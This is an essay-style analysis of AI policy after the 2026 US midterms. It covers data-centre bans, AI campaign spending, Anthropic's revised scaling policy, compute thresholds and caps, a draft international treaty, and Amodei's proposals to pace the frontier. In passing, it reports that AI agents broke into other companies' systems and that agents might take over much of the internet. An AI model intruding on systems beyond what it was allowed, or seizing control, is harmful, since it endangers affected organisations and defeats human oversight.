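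The measures could slow AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned American data-centre capacity. But voters complained mainly about electricity bills, water and the environment, and a company can meet those objections by building somewhere else. A town's ban applies only to its own land. *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a column in which the journalist Casey Newton points out that developers can move data centres to other states, to other countries or "even into space".

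It is doubtful that AI decided the national result. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes this partly to voters' anxiety about technology. Gina Hinojosa became governor of Texas after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Yet Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 defeated House Republicans had records favourable to AI, but this shows little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Hashim concludes that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local contests.

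The campaign groups that spent money on AI had very different results. Gage puts spending at $27.9 million by the group that wants light regulation and $44.4 million by its opponents, a total of $72.3 million.

| Group | Where the money came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Lost all three competitive general-election races it entered |
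| Public First | Mainly Anthropic, which gave $40 million | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Nine of those ten candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so this was less of a defeat for the AI industry than it looks. Public First's record is the most revealing because it backed candidates from both parties with the same message. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, its Republicans should have done better. The results will still frighten politicians who had expected the industry's money to protect them. OpenAI's president and Anthropic were among the largest donors on opposite sides, so much of the argument over AI is between its builders.

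Hashim expects the new Congress, which takes office in January 2027, to pass a law in its first few months requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. (He writes for Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute.) Democrats have also promised hearings and subpoenas, and some may propose making developers strictly liable for harm or pausing data-centre construction nationally. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that Trump can veto any of these bills. Hashim's highest early estimates give Democrats 261 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so overriding a veto would take another 29 representatives and 11 senators. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill anyway, because he hates losing.

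### Whether use is consent

More than a billion people now use AI. Those who think this settles the matter can argue that using a product shows what people want from it, while answering a poll commits them to nothing. Use has also grown as opinion has worsened. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that both AI use and the share of people who expected AI to do harm had risen. On this argument, people would stop using AI if they truly thought it was a threat.

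Philosophers have long argued about this kind of consent. John Locke held that anyone who enjoys a country's protection, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor man who speaks no foreign language cannot freely choose to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and "consents" to the captain's authority only because he would otherwise have to jump into the sea. Consent means something only if a person can refuse without severe hardship and if refusing can change the outcome.

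Most people could give up chatbots without serious harm, but a growing number can't easily do so at work. NORC found that daily use for professional purposes rose from 15% to 23% in the same seven months, and some of those people were presumably following their employer's instructions. One person's refusal also makes no difference to whether human-level AI gets built. A teacher who deletes her chatbot loses its help and will still live in a world with human-level AI if somebody builds it. People can therefore use AI and object to how it is governed without contradicting themselves. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and is frustrated with Trump for letting AI companies do whatever they want.

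People who use today's models have also not agreed to the next ones, which they may know nothing about. Their use is better evidence of what society would lose by giving up existing AI, a loss that campaigners for a halt should take seriously. Subscribers' payments also help fund the next model, so they contribute to building human-level AI even if subscribing doesn't mean they support it.

### Whether the law will catch up

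The optimistic view is that public opinion has changed before the law, as it often does, and that the law will follow. Data centres were barely a political issue in 2025, but a year later voters in both parties were restricting them, and candidates who had welcomed them changed their minds. Congressional staff didn't expect this. In the spring, only 6% of senior aides thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three main concerns (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). A serious accident could make superintelligence as prominent an issue as data centres within weeks, and a majority that already wants caution would then be ready to support a law.

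On a pessimistic reading, this majority is broad but won't bind anyone in time. Newton cites social media as a warning, because years of public anger after 2016 produced no meaningful regulation from Congress. Opposition to data centres grew quickly because people could see the buildings and read their electricity bills, but human-level AI will have no comparably visible effects before it arrives. Voters may therefore get the things they are willing to punish politicians over, such as cheaper electricity, while whether to build human-level AI stays near the bottom of their list.

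The evidence fits the pessimistic reading better on whether to build AGI, and the optimistic reading better on how to regulate it. If Congress passed a testing law in 2027, that would be a response to public opinion, and the law could give the public a real chance to refuse AGI if it let officials withhold approval before training. But so far Americans have told pollsters that they want AI to slow down, voted mainly on other issues, and blocked some data centers. They have not yet had a binding vote, in an election or an assembly, on whether to build human-level AI.

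## Creating decision points on purpose

AI development won't force anyone to hold such a vote, but people can create a decision point by agreeing in advance that work must stop for a review at a stated stage. Cities do this when they make builders wait for an inspector before covering the foundations. Construction could continue without the pause, but at that stage the inspector can still see any mistakes and the builders can still fix them cheaply.

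For AI, the stated point might be a capability that a model shows in tests, an amount of computing power, or a number of days after training ends.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case for if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Under such a commitment, a developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a specific dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to ensure that customers couldn't easily get that help and that nobody could steal the model.

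People can accept the same promise while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks it will be twenty years before a model can help a novice make a weapon expects the promise to burden no one until then, and someone who expects such a model next year gets the safeguards in time. Companies can also try out the tests before legislators make them law. Karnofsky saw the risk that careful companies would keep their promises while careless ones rushed ahead.

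Anthropic adopted such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic tested its own models and judged the results. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

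The policy did affect how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company applied stricter safeguards because its staff could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. It was sensible not to wait for proof, because the tests can miss a capability.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new version allows more flexible responses. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

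Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and is married to its president, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. Readers then argued about what his own definition of an if-then commitment had implied. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay thought it would be odd to read "we will delay" as "we will delay unless our competitors don't". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

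Karnofsky is right that the policy permitted the revision. But competition is the main reason to expect a company to cut corners, so a promise that lapses unless competitors make it too gives little protection when people most need it. Anthropic's answer in June, as Reuters' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports, was that a pause by one developer would mostly change who leads and would not start a worldwide deliberation.

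The new policy had its first important test on 10 November, when Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The day before the disclosure, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model did not meet the threshold by itself.

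Under the policy, Anthropic now plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and risk reports that outsiders review. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop training. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

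So the threshold worked as an alarm but did not create a decision point for society. One company set the threshold, judged that it had been reached, and decided what to do next. The company can also keep rewriting the policy, which had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) by July, less than five months after version 3.0.

### Compute thresholds

A government that doesn't want to rely on a company's tests can measure how much computation was used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

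Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate this total. A common rule of thumb is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure corrects it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

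6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or twice the threshold.

Counting operations is especially useful because a developer has to book the chips in advance, so it knows the total before training begins. The Act therefore requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The company must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

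However, the Act does not require anyone to get permission before training a model. The Commission has no power to stop a training run in California, and a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories may not be covered by the rules at all. A company that meets all its duties under the Act can still build human-level AI.

The measure also weakens over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations to train would take an eighth of that two years later, so a model with the ability could stay well below the threshold. A developer can further reduce the computing power needed by starting from an existing model or by training a new one on an existing model's answers.

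Developers also improve a model's results after its main training. Some train it further in reasoning, and many let it work on one problem for minutes or hours. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. The European total includes later rounds of training but not the computing power used to run the finished model, so a company could put a million copies of a model to work on AI research without adding to the total.

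A fixed threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, including many that hardly anyone considered dangerous. This is why the Commission can change the threshold. The United States had a similar rule under President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025.

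### A cap on computation

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes turning the threshold into a limit that nobody may pass. It calls for indefinite caps on the computation used to train a single neural network and on how fast the network runs. Governments would set both caps nationally and by international agreement, and security features in the chips would verify compliance. A chip might, for example, stop working after a certain number of operations unless it received a new licence code.

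He starts from the estimate that about 10^25 operations were enough for AI to match typical people at many intellectual tasks. He estimates that people process text at roughly 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. At the higher speed, a brain would also perform about 10^25 operations in 30 years, although he calls such estimates very rough. He thinks that using much more computation, or running AI faster, could take it through a "gate", beyond which people could not control it. He argues that systems inside the gate could provide nearly all the benefits people want from AI.

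Of all these devices, a cap on computing power comes closest to a decision by society not to build superintelligence, because it applies before training and has no end date. But if the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the cap would have to halve just as often to hold ability constant. After about four and a half years, a fixed cap would allow models as capable as ones that once needed a hundred times as much computation. A cap might slow progress in algorithms, since researchers need computing power to test new ones, but it would probably not end that progress.

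Aguirre, by contrast, has raised his number. In 2024 he suggested that AI might go from competing with people to surpassing them at about 10^25 operations. His 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, proposed a training cap of 10^27 operations. He also wrote in 2024 that no system could outperform the best human experts at their own work, which is no longer true in mathematics. A government that adopted a cap now would have to decide whether to withdraw existing models or only stop stronger ones.

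### A draft treaty

A cap in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the coalition. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the amount used to train GPT-4, and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement easier to evade, since better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits.

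The draft doesn't assume the parties trust each other. They would track AI chips from the factories that make them, and anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find hidden sites.

The number 16 makes sense given how fast the chips are. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that in training, so 16 chips would take about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. But somebody who hid 1,600 chips, which might cost about $50 million, could reach it in 18 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find fairly small stocks among the millions of chips that already exist.

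The limit is low enough to tolerate some cheating, because a training run slightly over it would still use far less computing power than GPT-4's did in 2022. The ban on research is harder to verify, since researchers can develop ideas without a data centre, and it would restrict what scientists can study and publish. The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. Trump's refusal even to discuss shared limits with Xi suggests that an agreement is far off.

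### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei's plan is less drastic, but he has more influence than most people who draft treaties. In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that governments should block or reverse the release of any that failed safety tests. By September, Amodei also wanted developers to slow down, because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

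That essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about the dangers of later ones was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He added that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that a slower pace would give people more time to deliberate.

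His November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, describes its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, test and audit the models. The government can block a release or a training run.
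3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A qualified agency blocks any model that reaches a stated capability without matching safety and security.

The power to block training is the most important of these for a society that wants to decide. In his follow-up, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), Parekh calls the combination of the second and fifth principles something close to a licence to train. An agency could stop a model before it existed, even if the model posed no immediate danger. That resembles the greenlight Lazar and Pascal want, but the agency would consider only whether a company could build the model safely. If a model passed its tests, the agency would have no grounds to refuse it, even if most people didn't want machines that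 could replace them at work.

Evaluators inside a company would give such an agency information it could not easily get from outside. The closest existing example is METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR had about eleven weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. They also say that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. This partly answers Karpf's question about who would pay such evaluators.

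Karpf also cites a critic, SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The study supports that objection, since Anthropic controlled which evidence METR could publish, although METR kept the right to say that something was missing. A law could guarantee evaluators access and let them show everything to a regulator, but they would still only be reporting what they found, and somebody else would have to make the decision.

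### What a society could deliberate in 90 days

A government can make a grave decision in three months. Truman announced the hydrogen bomb programme 93 days after the meeting where his advisers opposed it, but he moved that quickly by leaving the public out. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who judged genetic engineering needed months of hearings. The scientists who studied leaded petrol had about seven months and still could not tell whether long exposure was harmful. Congress can take several years to act, as Amodei wrote in June.

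An assembly of citizens could meet a 90-day deadline only if a government had recruited and briefed its members beforehand. Belgium's panel on AI needed only three weekends once it began. The members could question the company's staff and the evaluators, read the test results and vote. They could not do the job if the company withheld the most informative evidence.

They would also need a question they could answer in the time they had. Ninety days might be enough to judge whether one model is safe enough to help build the next, but an assembly that met anew for each model might never reach the much larger question of whether people want human-level AI. Its members would pause before each new model but, like Quinn's self-torturer with his dial, would compare each step only with the last. A yearly review of how far AI had come, and of where it should stop, would suit the larger question better.

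What happens when the 90 days end matters just as much. If the company may proceed unless somebody objects, a divided or distracted public gives permission by default. If the company needs approval, it has to wait through any delay, and a government could always ask for more time. Amodei's waiting period appears to be of the first kind, although the power to block a training run would let an agency step in.

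Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. If a company trained a much stronger model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of this research for about 8% of the time before its successor arrived, and a 90-day wait for about half. Researchers could still use older models during the wait, so it would slow progress by less than those percentages suggest. Two weeks might be long enough for a company's own staff to find a serious fault, but it is too short for any public body to do much.

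### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape its rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that such rules would not work for the many small models businesses adapt for their own use. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, he had earlier warned that this agenda could lead to a ban on open-source models.

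The argument about fixed costs is sound in general, since a $10 million audit is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but would ruin one with ten employees. But Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can afford an audit. Exempting smaller companies also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

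Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, had answered a similar complaint in August by pointing out that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Aviation is an obvious example, but Sacks could cite it for his side too, because only two companies now make most of the world's large airliners.

The change between Amodei's two essays is a better reason for suspicion. In September he suggested two ways to slow progress, by limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or by blocking models that are too capable for their safeguards. In November he preferred the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. That argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Still, if Anthropic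 cared only about its rivals, it would be odd for it to want a law that let an agency stop its own training. Legislators can adopt the power to block training and write the thresholds themselves.

Sacks also doubts the danger. He told CBS News that fears of AI were "becoming a panic", and he thinks developers are responsible for making their products safe (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, CBS News). If he is right, even a well-designed decision point would waste time. But an if-then rule should burden developers least when the danger is imaginary, because no model would reach the capability that triggers it. Karnofsky originally made this argument, and Sacks's point about fixed costs counters it only for the tests, which cost money even if no model is dangerous.

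### The charge of weakness

Other critics think the plan does far too little. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters, including a former employee who had resigned over safety, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that its business depends on AI that improves AI, that it would lose to its rivals without such AI, and that it will not slow down alone.

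A month after that filing, Anthropic did slow down a little. It postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, to January, to improve their alignment and security, and began moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They may tolerate more caution than executives fear, or they may not have expected six weeks to make much difference.

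The plan also looks weak by Amodei's own standard. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would not stop all progress, and even if they did, it would take about four to six of them to add up to one year. Most of the delay would have to come from the agency's power to block models, and how long that delay lasted would depend on how strict the agency was.

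Amodei, who rejects a complete halt, replies that even a modest law would bind every frontier company in the country, which a promise cannot do. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Parekh notes that they didn't specify a waiting period, enforcement or a role for government. Even a weak law would be stronger than their proposal, but Congress had not passed one by early December.

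### Who can move the threshold

The table compares the devices by the five conditions for a decision by society.

| Device | Can people recognise the point in advance? | Is there time to act? | Who can refuse? | Whom would a refusal bind? | Do the people affected have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's if-then policy | Only if tests or forecasts are right | As much as the company allows | The company | That company | No |
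| EU compute threshold | Yes, before training | Some, but nobody has to wait | The European Commission, over sales in Europe | Companies that sell there | Through elected governments and the European Parliament |
| Aguirre's cap | Yes, but what it permits grows | Yes, with no end date | Governments that adopt it | Builders in those countries | Through those governments |
| Draft treaty | Yes, if inspectors find the chips | Until the parties lift the limits | The parties | Builders in member countries | Only where voters choose the government |
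| Amodei's proposed law | Only if tests are right | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency objects | A government agency | Frontier companies under American law | Through Congress |

Computing power is easy to count in advance but is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Capability matters more, but developers can't measure it with confidence until they have a model to test, and sometimes not even then. For example, Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. It then relied on forecasts to declare its threshold met, which avoids waiting for evidence that comes too late. But outsiders have not seen enough of those forecasts to check them.

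People have to set thresholds before the evidence is in, so some will turn out to be wrong, and somebody needs the power to correct them. The same power lets people remove a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Trump ended Biden's reporting rule with just a signature. While competitors were moving fast, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

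A legislature could reduce this problem by making thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, an agency might be able to lower a limit by itself but need a public vote of the legislature to raise it. Austria's ban on nuclear power after the Zwentendorf vote worked in a similar way. Only another referendum could lift it, so no minister or power company could reverse the decision alone.
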